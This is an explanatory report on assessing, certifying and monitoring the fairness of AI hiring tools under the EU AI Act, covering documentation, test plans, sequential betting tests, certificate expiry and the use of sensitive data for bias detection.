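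The AI Act requires two sets of documents that could hold this information. The *technical documentation* is for authorities and notified bodies. Article 11 requires the provider to complete it before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date, and Annex IV lists its minimum contents. The *instructions for use*, covered by Article 13, go to the deployer.

| What an assessor needs | Technical documentation | Instructions for use | What the Act does not require |
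|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Required | Required | – |
| Exact version | Required | Not listed | Telling buyers which version the provider tested |
| Affected groups | Groups on whom deployers will use the system | Performance by group, "when appropriate" | A fixed list that includes intersectional groups |
| Measure and its justification | Metrics for "potentially discriminatory impacts"; why the performance metrics are appropriate | Metrics for accuracy | A named fairness measure |
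| Margin | Thresholds, as part of risk management | Not listed | A maximum gap |
| Origin and dates of the data | Origin and selection of training data; main characteristics of test data | Data information, "when appropriate" | Collection dates |
| Missing values | Cleaning methods for training data | Not listed | Counts for each group |
| Test plan | Procedures used | Not listed | A plan dated before the test |
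| All results | Test logs and all test reports, dated and signed | Performance by group, "when appropriate" | A list of abandoned tests |
| Mitigation tried | Design trade-offs and risk measures | Not listed | Failed attempts |
| Remaining disparities | Accuracy for specific groups; foreseeable sources of discrimination | Foreseeable risks to fundamental rights | Gaps with confidence intervals |

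The requirement to file "all test reports" should cover failed tests as well as successful ones, but a provider that informally tried ten versions and wrote up one could argue that only one report exists. The Annex IV list applies only "as applicable" to the system, and smaller companies may use a simplified form that the Commission has to draw up. The standards that could settle these details are still drafts.

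Accuracy figures for each group would not show the gap in selection rates, because the hiring tool is right more often about women than about men. The file would include the selection rates only if the provider chose them as a metric for discriminatory impacts.

Missing values can matter more than the choice of test. Suppose 2,100 people applied, and the reported gap of 4 points in men's favour leaves out 100 who did not state their sex. The tool selected 40 of those 100. If the 40 were all men and the other 60 all women, the gap among all applicants would be 8.5 points in men's favour. If the 40 were all women and the other 60 all men, women would be 0.9 points ahead. Leaving out 5% of the applicants therefore makes the reported gap much less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

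The file should also identify any language model inside the tool, since replacing it can reverse the tool's bias. Annex IV covers this by requiring the versions of relevant software and a description of any pre-trained systems from other companies.

### Why the test plan comes first

The hiring tool fails an equivalence test with a five-point margin on selection rates, true positive rates and precision. It passes on false positive rates, where the gap is 0.5 points and the 90% interval runs from −3.1 to 4.1 points. A provider that chose its measure after seeing these results might submit only the false positive rates, reported correctly and with a sensible explanation of why employers care about unqualified hires.

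Repeating the test has a similar effect. A tool just beyond the margin has about a 5% chance of passing a single test. If the provider can test it on five separate samples and submit the best result, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23%. The assessor can allow for this only if they know about all five tests.

Before anyone looks at the results, the provider should write a test plan that states the system version, groups, fairness measure, margin, significance level, sample size, treatment of missing values and rule for adding data. Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to define metrics and thresholds in advance, but not to deposit the plan with anyone. The date on the test report shows only when somebody signed it, so the provider could have written the plan after seeing the results. Sending the plan to the assessor before looking at the results would prove that the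 plan came first.

The plan should also specify applications that the provider has not yet seen, such as those that arrive in the following six months.

An assessor with a fixed plan can still follow up a surprise, such as an unexpected penalty for career breaks, provided the report labels the finding as unplanned. If the finding suggests harm, that is a good reason to run a new test. An unplanned favourable result should not replace the planned one, because the provider has a strong incentive to keep looking until it finds a favourable result.

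### How an equality body would read the file

*How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024) explains how equality bodies, the public institutions that work against discrimination, can use the documents they obtain through market surveillance authorities. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, published the guide. If the documents are not enough to establish whether a system has infringed fundamental rights, an equality body designated by its government can ask the authority to arrange technical tests.

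Mittelstadt mainly warns that the provider defines both the intended purpose and the expected level of accuracy. Suppose a skin cancer screening system works well on light skin and badly on dark skin. Its provider could describe it as a system for light-skinned patients, or declare a low expected accuracy for everyone else, and either way the system would be working as intended. An equality body should ask instead whether somebody could build a system that works comparably well for patients with darker skin.

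The choice of groups and metrics can also hide a disparity, so the equality body should ask why the provider chose them and whether it tested intersectional groups. It should check where the data came from, whether incomplete records are more common in some groups, and who validated the system and on what data. If the file contains results for only one metric or only for broad groups, the body can request further tests.

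The record of mitigation matters because a provider can close a gap without helping anyone, which Mittelstadt calls "levelling down". The hiring tool would have equal selection rates if it rejected 40 more men, but no additional woman would get an interview. An equality body that saw only the final rates could not tell this from a real improvement.

According to Mittelstadt, the EU Court of Justice prefers to compare the people who satisfy a rule with those who do not, in both the disadvantaged and the advantaged group. The file should therefore contain the number of people selected and rejected in each group, as well as an impact ratio.

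An equality body can use these powers effectively only if it receives documents it can understand. Mittelstadt notes that the Act's provision for documentation in an "accessible language and format" is open to interpretation. In its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment*, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) asked for revisions to help such bodies obtain, understand and use the documentation promptly.

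### Building a fairness argument

A complete file could still be a pile of unrelated reports. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, offer a way to organise it. Their assessment catalogue, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For the fairness of the hiring tool, an assessor would work through these steps:

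1. Describe the tool and its purpose, and mark where it ends and the employer's other software begins.
2. Judge how much harm unfair results could do, which determines whether fairness needs a detailed analysis.
3. Identify the risks and set objectives, such as preventing the tool from disadvantaging women.
4. Set criteria for meeting the objectives, such as a maximum gap in selection rates.
5. Document the measures taken in the data, the AI component, the surrounding software and the tool's operation.
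6. Assess whether the measures meet the criteria, then check for conflicts with other dimensions, such as data protection.

This structure makes gaps in the argument visible. For example, a provider that reports rebalancing its training data has to connect that step to a criterion and a risk.

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, tried the catalogue on part of an art installation called RIOT. A webcam captures a viewer's face, software called EmoPy predicts the viewer's emotion, and the film changes accordingly. They chose RIOT partly because EmoPy was open source and appeared well documented.

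Autischer and colleagues collected code, articles, a TED talk and a video, and treated them as the system's documentation. The installation's creators had not disclosed which trained model they used or which emotions it recognised, so the team assumed that it was the standard EmoPy model and that it recognised anger, fear, calm and surprise. The system they assessed may therefore differ from the one visitors encountered.

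Four of the six dimensions carried a medium risk, and the assessors examined two of these, reliability and fairness. They concluded that reliability could be certified with better testing and documentation. Fairness could not be certified without significant further work, because the documentation contained too little analysis of bias and did not define fairness metrics or target groups. The lead developer answered questions, but the development team had moved on and nobody could fix the problems.

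Autischer and colleagues found that the catalogue organised the work well but took a long time, contained near-duplicate questions, and gave little guidance on how to answer them. The catalogue focuses on documentation and never addresses code directly. This could help a provider keep its code secret, but an assessor can also miss problems that the documents do not mention.

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) found such a problem in their next project, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, when they rebuilt the EmoPy model. Its accuracy of about 54% seemed acceptable, but its average confidence was only 27%, barely above the 25% of a model that spreads its probability evenly over four emotions. The training images also had no demographic labels, so the researchers estimated race, sex and age with FairFace software.

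The researchers added images, redesigned the model and raised its accuracy to 68%. Accuracy was then 70% for women and 66% for men, and nearly 70% for Caucasian people and 62% for African-American people, but only 46% for people aged 70 or over. The researchers could not find more images of older people, who were not the installation's main audience, and warned that this problem would have to be solved before the model was used for other purposes. They still declared that it met the catalogue's fairness criteria.

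Readers cannot check that verdict, because the paper gives a minimum accuracy of 60% but no maximum gap. Accuracy for older people is below even that minimum. Treating them as outside the main audience is close to the redefinition of purpose that Mittelstadt warns about, though the harm from a misread face at an art installation is small. The researchers point out that passing the catalogue does not establish compliance with the AI Act. They also found that documents were easier to produce during development than afterwards, which partly answers the complaint about the catalogue's workload.

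### Should providers report on themselves in public?

*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, by Teodorescu and colleagues, proposes that providers audit their own systems every year and publish the results on a central platform. Users would see several fairness metrics, with an explanation of each, and could filter them by protected attribute. The platform would show whether an independent auditor had checked the provider's report. Providers would keep timestamps and an encrypted copy of the data for later checks, and officials would audit some providers at random. Providers that complied could display a badge similar to the CE mark.

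Such a platform would let employers compare tools and let researchers notice implausible results. It would also keep a record that a provider could not quietly change. But the provider would still select the data and run the calculations. A timestamp can show that a dataset has not changed since the provider stored it, but not whether the provider removed awkward cases before then.

Random audits would deter misreporting only if they were frequent or the penalties were large. If misreporting earned a provider €100,000 a year and officials audited 2% of providers annually, the fine would have to exceed €5 million to make misreporting unprofitable, even if every audit detected it. Teodorescu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme would not be easy to enforce. New York City already makes employers publish summaries of their bias audits, so the quality of those summaries gives some indication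 of what a larger platform would contain.

*A Seven-Layer Model for Standardising AI Fairness Assessment* (2022) instead assigns testing and certification to a team other than the developers, using a standard process. The two proposals could work together if the platform reserved its badge for independently audited reports, because giving everyone the same badge would remove much of the reason to pay for an audit.

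### How much should the public see?

Providers have good reason not to publish the whole file, since a description of the tool's features and training methods could help competitors copy it. But an applicant can understand a fairness test without seeing the source code. Providers can publish the measure, margin, sample sizes and results, which reveal little about how the tool works, and the assessor can examine the rest in confidence.

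Privacy is a stronger objection, because results for small groups can identify people. If an employer published that its tool had rejected both of the deaf women who applied, their colleagues might work out who they were. Leaving out the small group may not help. If the employer reported that the tool selected 460 of 1,000 women, and 459 of the 998 without a disability, a reader could subtract to find that it selected one of the two with a disability.

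A public platform with filters would make this problem worse. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* estimates that seven protected attributes require 5,040 fairness scores, but that is the number of ways to order the attributes in a list. If each attribute had only two categories, there would be 2,186 possible groups, more than the hiring tool's 2,000 applicants. The public version should therefore omit small groups and any totals that would reveal them, while the assessor should receive the full counts.

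Publishing unfavourable results could also lead to lawsuits, which might discourage providers from looking for problems. But if a system is presumed non-compliant until shown otherwise, a provider must test it to get a certificate, so the risk of a lawsuit is a weak reason for keeping the results secret.

### A one-page fairness statement

A public statement for the hiring tool could look like the one below. The version numbers, dates and earlier test are invented.

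| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| System | Hiring tool, version 3.2, with a fixed cut-off score |
| Intended use | First sift of applications for logistics and communications jobs |
| Groups | Women compared with men. Too few women over 60 applied for a separate verdict |
| Measure | Gap in selection rates, because the records of who was qualified may be biased |
| Standard | Gap below 5 points and impact ratio of at least 0.80, using equivalence tests at the 5% level |
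| Data | 2,100 applications from January to June 2026, less 100 from people who did not state their sex |
| Test plan | Deposited with the assessor on 1 December 2025 |
| Main result | Selected 500 of 1,000 men and 460 of 1,000 women. Gap of 4 points (90% interval 0.3 to 7.7). Ratio of 0.92 (0.85 to 0.99) |
| Results by job | Logistics: 60% of men and 61% of women. Communications: 35% of men and 36% of women |
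| Other measures | True positive rate: 75% for men and 80% for women. False positive rate: 12.5% and 12%. Precision: 90% and 87% |
| Effect of missing data | The true figures for all 2,100 applicants could range from 8.5 points in men's favour to 0.9 in women's favour |
| Earlier tests and mitigation | Version 3.1 had a gap of 7 points in September 2025. The provider then stopped using the time since an applicant's last job |
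| Verdict | Insufficient information about the gap. No certificate |

If version 3.2 later passed a test on more applicants, the new statement should still include this result. An employer who saw only the pass could not tell how many attempts it had taken.

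## How should fairness be monitored after certification?

A fairness certificate describes one version of a tool, at one cut-off score, tested on one set of applicants. If any of these changes, the true gap may move outside the margin, so someone has to keep measuring it. Repeating an ordinary significance test every month is a poor way to do this, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm.

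### How a valid certificate goes out of date

The gap can grow even if nobody changes the software. Suppose the hiring tool keeps selecting 60% of men and 61% of women for logistics jobs, and 35% of men and 36% of women for communications jobs. If the share of women who apply for communications rises from 60% to 80% and men's applications stay the same, women's overall selection rate falls from 46% to 41%. The gap grows from 4 points to 9, although the tool treats each application as before. Monitoring only the gap within each job would miss this change, so it makes sense to track the overall gap as well.

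Deployers can change the result by moving the cut-off. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the women's average is a tenth of a standard deviation lower than the men's. A cut-off that selects 50% of men selects 46% of women, as in the running example. If an employer with few vacancies raises the cut-off until the tool selects 2% of men, it selects about 1.6% of women. The gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to less than half a point, but the impact ratio falls from 0.92 to 0.78, below the four-fifths threshold.

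Updates can have larger effects, since a new language model inside the tool may reverse its bias. The tool's own decisions also affect its later data. If it rejects most people with career breaks, fewer of them may apply, and a retrained version will have few examples of them doing well in the job.

Changes in other software can also affect a certified system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives the example of a hospital where one system's risk scores feed into two others. A routine update improves the first system's accuracy for elderly patients, but the other two may now receive scores outside the range on which their makers validated them. Similarly, an update to the software that reads CVs could give a hiring tool inputs outside its validated range.

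### What the AI Act requires after sale

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it after sale, in proportion to its risks. The provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to judge whether it still complies. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse the system's interactions with other AI systems. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. The Commission must issue guidance with a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk duties start to apply to hiring tools.

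The article sets no schedule, statistical test or alarm level. A provider could formally comply by checking overall accuracy once a year, which would miss a growing gap in selection rates. The provider also depends largely on employers for data about real applicants.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. According to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), these include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination belongs in the last category. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement, which harms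 people's collective interests across several member states.

It is unclear when a disparity becomes an incident. A six-point gap is not in itself an infringement, since the employer may be able to justify it. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), the draft treats only large-scale interference with fundamental rights as reportable, and gives discriminatory recruitment software as an example. A complaint from one rejected applicant is therefore not necessarily a serious incident. The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025 for this guidance, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft after the 2026 amendments.

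The reporting deadline depends on when the provider becomes aware of a problem, so a provider might prefer not to look for one. The duty to monitor actively is meant to prevent this, but it would work better if the monitoring plan specified which results require an investigation. After a report, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority must act within seven days of receiving the report, and it must also notify the public bodies that protect fundamental rights.

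### When a change requires a new assessment

Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128, part of the Act's preamble, suggests a lower bar because it refers to changes that "may affect" compliance.

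CERRE applies these rules to a retailer's hiring tool. Most of CERRE's cases have no clear answer yet, because the Commission is still preparing guidelines. The last column of the table gives a suggested rule for a fairness certificate, which can be stricter than the Act.

| Change | Status under the Act | Suggested effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Employer also uses the tool for promotions, with staff data and video analysis | Probably substantial | It does not cover the new use |
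| Employer uses it for all its jobs, not just entry-level ones | Unclear | It does not cover the new jobs |
| Employer retrains it on the last 12 months of applications | Unclear | Assessor tests the new version |
| Employer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off | Unclear | It covers only settings that the assessor tested |
| Vendor replaces the language model | Depends partly on whether the first assessment anticipated it | It lapses until the tool passes again |

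An employer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties. A small change in settings could therefore have large legal consequences, so vendors have good reason to state the permitted settings clearly. The new assessment need not repeat every test, because under the EU's general guide to product rules, manufacturers can keep test results for aspects that a modification does not affect.

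CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider that lists retraining and new language models as planned changes may avoid later assessments. The Act's exemption for planned changes to self-learning systems gives providers similar freedom. A plan that says only that the tool will learn from new applications would permit almost any gap. A useful plan would limit the gap that a planned change may produce, and any version that exceeded the limit would need a new assessment.

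### Why monthly tests raise too many alarms

Suppose an assessor tests a perfectly fair tool every month at the 5% significance level, using that month's applicants. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or 46%. Over three years it is 84%.

A Bonferroni correction for 12 tests sets each level at 0.42%, which leaves none of the 5% total for tests after the first year. An assessor who does not know how long the tool will be in use could instead set the first level at 2.5% and halve it for each later test. These levels never add up to more than 5%, but the twelfth would be about 0.001%, so that test would rarely detect a problem.

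Separate monthly tests also ignore the evidence from earlier months. With 100 men and 100 women a month and true selection rates of 50% and 40%, each test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about 30% of the time. A *sequential test* is designed to combine the evidence from several months, which can be convincing even if each month's evidence is weak. The chance of a false alarm stays within the set limit however often the assessor looks at the data.

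### Testing by betting

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) adapts a sequential statistical method to fairness. The assessor makes imaginary bets that the tool is unfair. If the imaginary money grows enough, the assessor flags the tool as unfair.

1. Start with 1 unit of money.
2. As applicants arrive, pair each man with a woman, without looking at the tool's decisions.
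3. Record each decision as 1 for selected and 0 for rejected, and subtract the woman's result from the man's.
4. Multiply the money by 1 plus 0.2 times this difference.
5. Raise the alarm if the money reaches 20. Otherwise, continue with the next pair.

If *K* is the money, *m* the man's result and *w* the woman's, the fourth step is

$$K_t=K_{t-1}\times\big(1+0.2\,(m_t-w_t)\big)$$

| Decisions about the pair | Multiply by | Chance if both true rates are 50% | Chance if men's rate is 50% and women's is 40% |
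|---|---|---|---|
| Only the man is successful | 1.2 | 25% | 30% |
| Same decision for both | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Only the woman is successful | 0.8 | 25% | 20% |

If the true rates are equal, gains and losses are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1 and the expected amount of money never changes. Imagine 1,000 assessors who each start with 1 unit, monitor a different fair tool and stop if they reach 20 units. Together they start with 1,000 units, and their average total stays at 1,000. Since nobody's money can fall below zero, an average of at most 50 assessors can reach 20 units, because any more would push the average total above 1,000. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if the assessor checks after every pair and chooses when to stop. This is a case of Ville's inequality.

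If the true rates are 50% and 40%, the bets favour the assessor. In a typical run, 30% of the pairs multiply the money by 1.2 and 20% multiply it by 0.8, so average growth per pair is

$$1.2^{0.3}\times 0.8^{0.2}\approx 1.0101$$

If the money grows by about 1% per pair, it takes roughly 300 pairs to reach 20, since ln 20 ÷ ln 1.0101 is 298. The wait varies by chance and would exceed 600 pairs in about one run in ten. With 100 pairs a month, the assessor would typically raise the alarm after three months.

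#### Choosing the size of the bet

The factor of 0.2 is the best fixed bet for true rates of 50% and 40%, but it is too large for the hiring tool's rates of 50% and 46%. With it, the money would slowly shrink in a typical run. With a factor of 0.08, the assessor would detect the 4-point gap after about 1,900 pairs. Since the assessor doesn't know the gap in advance, Chugg and colleagues adjust the factor after each pair, using only the results so far. The 5% limit still holds because the assessor fixes each bet before seeing its outcome.

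Adjusting the bet also helps if the tool is fair at first and becomes unfair later. With a fixed factor of 0.2, 500 pairs from a fair tool would typically reduce the money to about 0.006 units. If a ten-point gap then appeared, the alarm would take about 800 more pairs instead of 300. In Chugg and colleagues' method, bets are small while the evidence is weak, so less money is lost. The assessor can also start a new game with 1 unit whenever the provider renews the certificate, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% per certificate instead of 5% over all time.

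Chugg and colleagues compared their betting method with repeated permutation tests on data about credit defaults, income and health insurance. Without a correction for repetition, the permutation tests sometimes detected a real gap sooner, but only at settings where they also raised false alarms more than half the time. When the researchers halved the significance level with each test, the permutation tests were usually slower than the betting method. In one experiment, the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, and the betting method still kept false alarms within its limit.

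#### Allowing for a margin

The game described so far presumes that the gap is zero, so with enough applicants it would eventually raise the alarm over a harmless difference. Chugg and colleagues handle a margin by subtracting it from the difference. With a margin of five points and a factor of 0.1, the assessor multiplies the money by

$$1+0.1\,(m_t-w_t-0.05)$$

The three possible multipliers are now 1.095, 0.995 and 0.895. The average multiplier is 1 if men's true lead is exactly five points, and below 1 if the lead is smaller. The assessor also plays a second game, with *m* and *w* exchanged, to catch a gap in women's favour. The assessor raises the alarm when either game reaches 40, instead of 20, which keeps the combined chance of a false alarm below 5%.

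Detection takes longer because only the part of the gap beyond the margin counts as evidence. It takes roughly 1,500 pairs when the true rates are 50% and 40%. When they are 50% and 43%, a gap only two points beyond the margin, it takes about 9,000 pairs even with the best fixed bet.

These games start from the assumption that the tool complies, unlike the equivalence test used for certification. That assumption is fair to a provider whose tool has recently passed, but the lack of an alarm is not evidence that the tool still complies. At an employer with 50 pairs of applicants a year, a ten-point gap could go undetected for 30 years. The certificate therefore needs an expiry date, after which the provider has to show again that the gap is within the margin.

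The assessor can also run that renewal test as a game, by betting that the gap is smaller than the margin. The multiplier for the upper limit is 1 + 0.1 × (0.05 − *m* + *w*), and a second game tests the limit on a lead for women. The provider passes once both games have reached 20. The chance of renewing a non-compliant tool's certificate is at most 5%, even if the provider keeps adding applicants until it passes. If both true rates are 50%, each game typically takes about 1,200 pairs.

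### Rechecking a new version with few queries

After an update, an assessor can run the new version on old applications without waiting for new ones. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* describes a way to stop an audit as soon as the evidence is clear. After each query, the auditor compares how well the data fit a gap above five points with how well they fit a gap below five points. The auditor then accepts the system, rejects it or continues, and declares the result inconclusive if the evidence is still unclear after at most 4,000 queries.

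The experiments compared three levels of auditor access: only the model's yes-or-no decisions, its scores, or its *logits* (the raw outputs before conversion into probabilities). The models predicted whether people had high incomes, using two sets of US census data. The table gives the average number of queries per audit for two models with non-compliant gaps in selection rates between men and women.

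| True gap | Decisions only | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |

The faster audits with scores and logits test something slightly different from audits with decisions, because they compare average outputs. Two groups can have equal average scores but different selection rates if their scores have different spreads. More access also did not always help. When the auditor tested true positive rates on one dataset, audits with decisions usually accepted correctly, while audits with logits were often inconclusive.

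When the auditor saw only decisions, early stopping rarely led to a wrong verdict. None of the 120 audits of non-compliant models ended in acceptance. But for two models whose true positive rates differed by about eight points, 70% and 80% of the audits were inconclusive. A fixed test on 3,362 cases was right every time, but the comparison is biased in its favor because the researchers had computed the correct answer from those same cases.

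The stopping limits come from a simpler test and carry no exact guarantee for this one. They are also set for a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a compliant model and a 20% chance of wrongly accepting a non-compliant one, but certification should have the lower error rate for wrong acceptance. The method is useful for a quick check of an update, but renewal should depend on a test with a proven limit on false certification.

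### A certificate with an expiry date

*Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes a *conformance claim*, which states how often a system fails in a particular setting, how confident the assessor is, and how long the claim is valid. The claim ends when that period runs out, or earlier if the configuration changes or monitoring raises an alarm. The proposal covers failure rates, so it would need several changes before it could be used to certify fairness.

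| Part of the claim | Original version | Version for group gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Exact model, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits | Also the cut-off score |
| Declared mix | Share of each type of task | Also how many men and women apply for each job |
| Limit | Maximum failure rate | Maximum gap and minimum impact ratio |
| Test before certification | Upper bound on the failure rate | Equivalence test |
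| Monitoring level | Maximum chance of a false alarm | The same, shared among all groups and directions |
| Expiry | After a number of cases | After a fixed period, or sooner if the applicant mix changes |
| Fallback | What replaces the system | Also the fallback's own gap |

The declared mix matters because the hiring tool's gap can double when women apply for different jobs. A deployer can also cheat by declaring a mix that makes the tool look good. In deVadoss's simulations, 421 of 500 deployments had failure rates above the limit, and deployers who could misstate the mix without penalty won certificates for about 46% of these. A penalty that grew with the difference between the declared and actual mix reduced this to 0.2% when set high enough. Such a penalty requires someone to observe the actual mix.

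A certificate for all users gives little protection to a small group. In another simulation, 1% of cases came from a group with a failure rate of 15%, three times the limit. An audit of 400 cases certified the system 85% of the time. The audit would have needed 31,200 cases to include enough from that group. Monitoring has the same problem, so an assessor should count the people in each group and let the certificate lapse for any group with too few.

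Frequent renewal creates another multiple-testing problem. The simulations covered 24 renewals, some of them for systems exactly at the limit. Halving the significance level at each renewal kept false certificates rare but renewed only 21% of the acceptable systems. Testing at 5% every time renewed 94% of them but produced at least one false certificate in 23% of the simulated histories. A third method, *alpha-investing*, increases the error allowance with each certificate. It renewed 92% of the acceptable systems and produced at least one false certificate in 34% of histories.

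In these simulations, testing at 5% every time did better than alpha-investing on both counts, and a smaller share of its certificates was false (1.6% compared with 2.7%). Alpha-investing is proven to limit a quantity close to that share, which would matter more if most applicants were non-compliant. For yearly renewal of a hiring tool's certificate, a new 5% test each time seems good enough.

The proposal treats every configuration change as a substantial modification, which is stricter than the AI Act. A security patch would end the certificate, and a tool retrained every week would lose its certificate every week. A practical compromise would be to suspend the certificate for the new version until the assessor had tested it on a confidential set of old applications. The certificate's main advantage over the Act's declaration is that a buyer could see when the evidence expires.

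### What an alarm should trigger

After an alarm, the assessor should first check the records, because a coding error or a batch of duplicate applications can look like discrimination. If the data are sound, the assessor should suspend the certificate and find out whether the applicants, the model or the settings changed. The provider should save a copy of the system before fixing anything. Under Article 73, a provider that has reported a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

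Suspending the certificate need not mean switching the tool off, because the employer's recruiters may have an even larger gap. An incident count that covered only the tool would miss this. As deVadoss shows, such a count always favours withdrawing the system, however harmful the alternative is. The employer should therefore measure its recruiters' selection rates before it needs the recruiters as a fallback.

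Most worrying results will fall short of an alarm. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose four responses, depending on the size of the gap, the precision of the estimate and the number of people behind it:

- *Mitigate* if the evidence of an important gap is strong and covers enough people.
- *Collect data* if the gap may be important but the sample is too small or the estimate too imprecise.
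- *Monitor* if there is a possible concern, but too little evidence to justify a special effort to collect data.
- *Take no action* if the evidence does not currently support any intervention.

The hiring tool selected 12 of 30 women over 60, and judging that result would probably require more data. A hospital should need less evidence to act than a shop that sends out advertising, because the stakes are higher.

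Fan and Wang tested their rule in simulations against a gap-only rule, which intervened whenever the measured gap was large enough. Their rule reduced false alarms from 37.4% to 3.7% and missed bias from 16.1% to 4.8%. The average loss from its decisions fell 19.2%, from 1.195 to 0.966. In 38 audits of benchmark datasets, the gap-only rule recommended mitigation 32 times and theirs 8 times. In the 24 audits where only the gap-only rule recommended mitigation, theirs recommended collecting data 20 times and monitoring 4 times.

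The 19.2% depends on the costs the researchers assigned to each mistake. Errors fell much more steeply than the total cost, presumably because collecting data and monitoring also have costs. A regulator that gave more weight to the interviews women lose while a provider waits for data could rank the rules differently.

The rule also performed poorly when real bias was rare. In that setting, the calibrated version's loss was 54.5% higher than that of the best available rule, because it triggered action too late. Fan and Wang did not follow any real deployments, so it is unknown whether organisations would collect the missing data. A certifier that adopted the four responses should attach a deadline to "collect data" and let the certificate lapse if the provider misses it.

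### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Selection rates can be calculated immediately, but error rates can't be calculated until outcomes are known. If an employer judges new staff after six months and 100 men and 100 women apply each month, the tool will have processed 1,200 applicants before the first results arrive. Monitoring should therefore start with selection rates and add error rates later. Records should link each outcome to the version of the tool that made the decision, or the assessor may attribute an old version's mistakes to a new one.

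Employers never observe outcomes for the applicants they reject, a problem that statisticians call *selective labels*. In the running example, if the employer hired all 500 selected men and 460 selected women, it could learn that 450 of the men and 400 of the women were qualified, but not how many of the 500 rejected men and 540 rejected women were. Women's true positive rate could be anywhere from 43%, if all the rejected women were qualified, to 100%, if none were. For men, the range is 47% to 100%. The data are therefore compatible with any gap from 57 percentage points in men's favour to 53 in women's.

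Precision is easier to monitor because it concerns only the people selected, but it can be misleading. A tool that selected only the most outstanding women would have high precision for women while rejecting many qualified women.

Chugg and colleagues' betting method can correct for uneven data collection by giving more weight to people who were less likely to enter the data. If an applicant had a one in 20 chance of inclusion, their result counts 20 times. This works only if everyone had some chance of inclusion, because weighting cannot account for people the employer never observes.

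An employer could create that chance by interviewing a random 5% of the applicants whom the tool rejected, without telling the interviewers which ones they were. In the running example, that would mean 25 men and 27 women. If 100 of the 540 rejected women were qualified, about 5 of the 27 would be. The employer would then estimate women's true positive rate at around 80%, with a 95% interval from roughly 70% to 95%, so it would need several rounds of hiring to learn much. Large weights also slow the betting method, since Chugg and colleagues' upper bound on the expected wait grows roughly with the square of the largest weight.

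An interview is only a substitute for seeing someone do the job, and biased interviewers would distort the result. But it costs the employer little and gives some rejected applicants a second chance. Lenders could similarly approve a few small loans at random, at some financial risk. A court can observe the people it releases, so it would have little need to detain people at random, and it could hardly do so anyway. But it never learns what the people it detains would have done if released, so any error rate that covers them will rest on assumptions, which a certificate should state.

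## What data, access and independence do assessors need?

An assessor cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them, and the provider of a hiring tool often lacks this information. The tool receives CVs, but the employer usually keeps any form on which applicants state their ethnicity or disability. Somebody has to collect the missing information or estimate it, and EU law restricts both.

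### When may a provider use sensitive data?

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives extra protection to *special categories* of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a provider can compare men with women under the ordinary rules. The provider needs a specific legal ground to compare ethnic groups, or disabled applicants with others.

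Article 4a of the AI Act supplies one. Under the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, a provider of a high-risk system may exceptionally process such data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, if it meets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
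- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data, and the provider documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

Since the 2026 amendments, the permission has also covered deployers, and providers of other AI systems such as tools that score applications for public permits. However, Article 4a does not require either group to look for bias. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked legislators to allow the processing only where strictly necessary, the National Law Review reported. Mondaq lists that standard among the safeguards that the political agreement reinstated.

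The first condition is easier to meet than it looks. Tests that only swap the names on invented job applications would not detect whether a system marks applicants down for career breaks, so a provider has a good reason to use real data.

The ban on sharing is a bigger problem because, read literally, it stops a provider that holds applicants' ethnicity from showing it to an independent assessor. The deletion rule may also prevent anyone from repeating the test a year later. Moving the decisions instead of the sensitive data partly solves both problems. The provider sends its decisions, labelled by applicant number, to the organisation that holds the ethnicity records, which returns only the number of people selected and rejected in each group. If the groups are large enough, these counts identify nobody, so the assessor can keep them. The assessor still has to check that the organisation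 matched the records correctly, perhaps by watching it run the assessor's own program.

### Asking people or estimating

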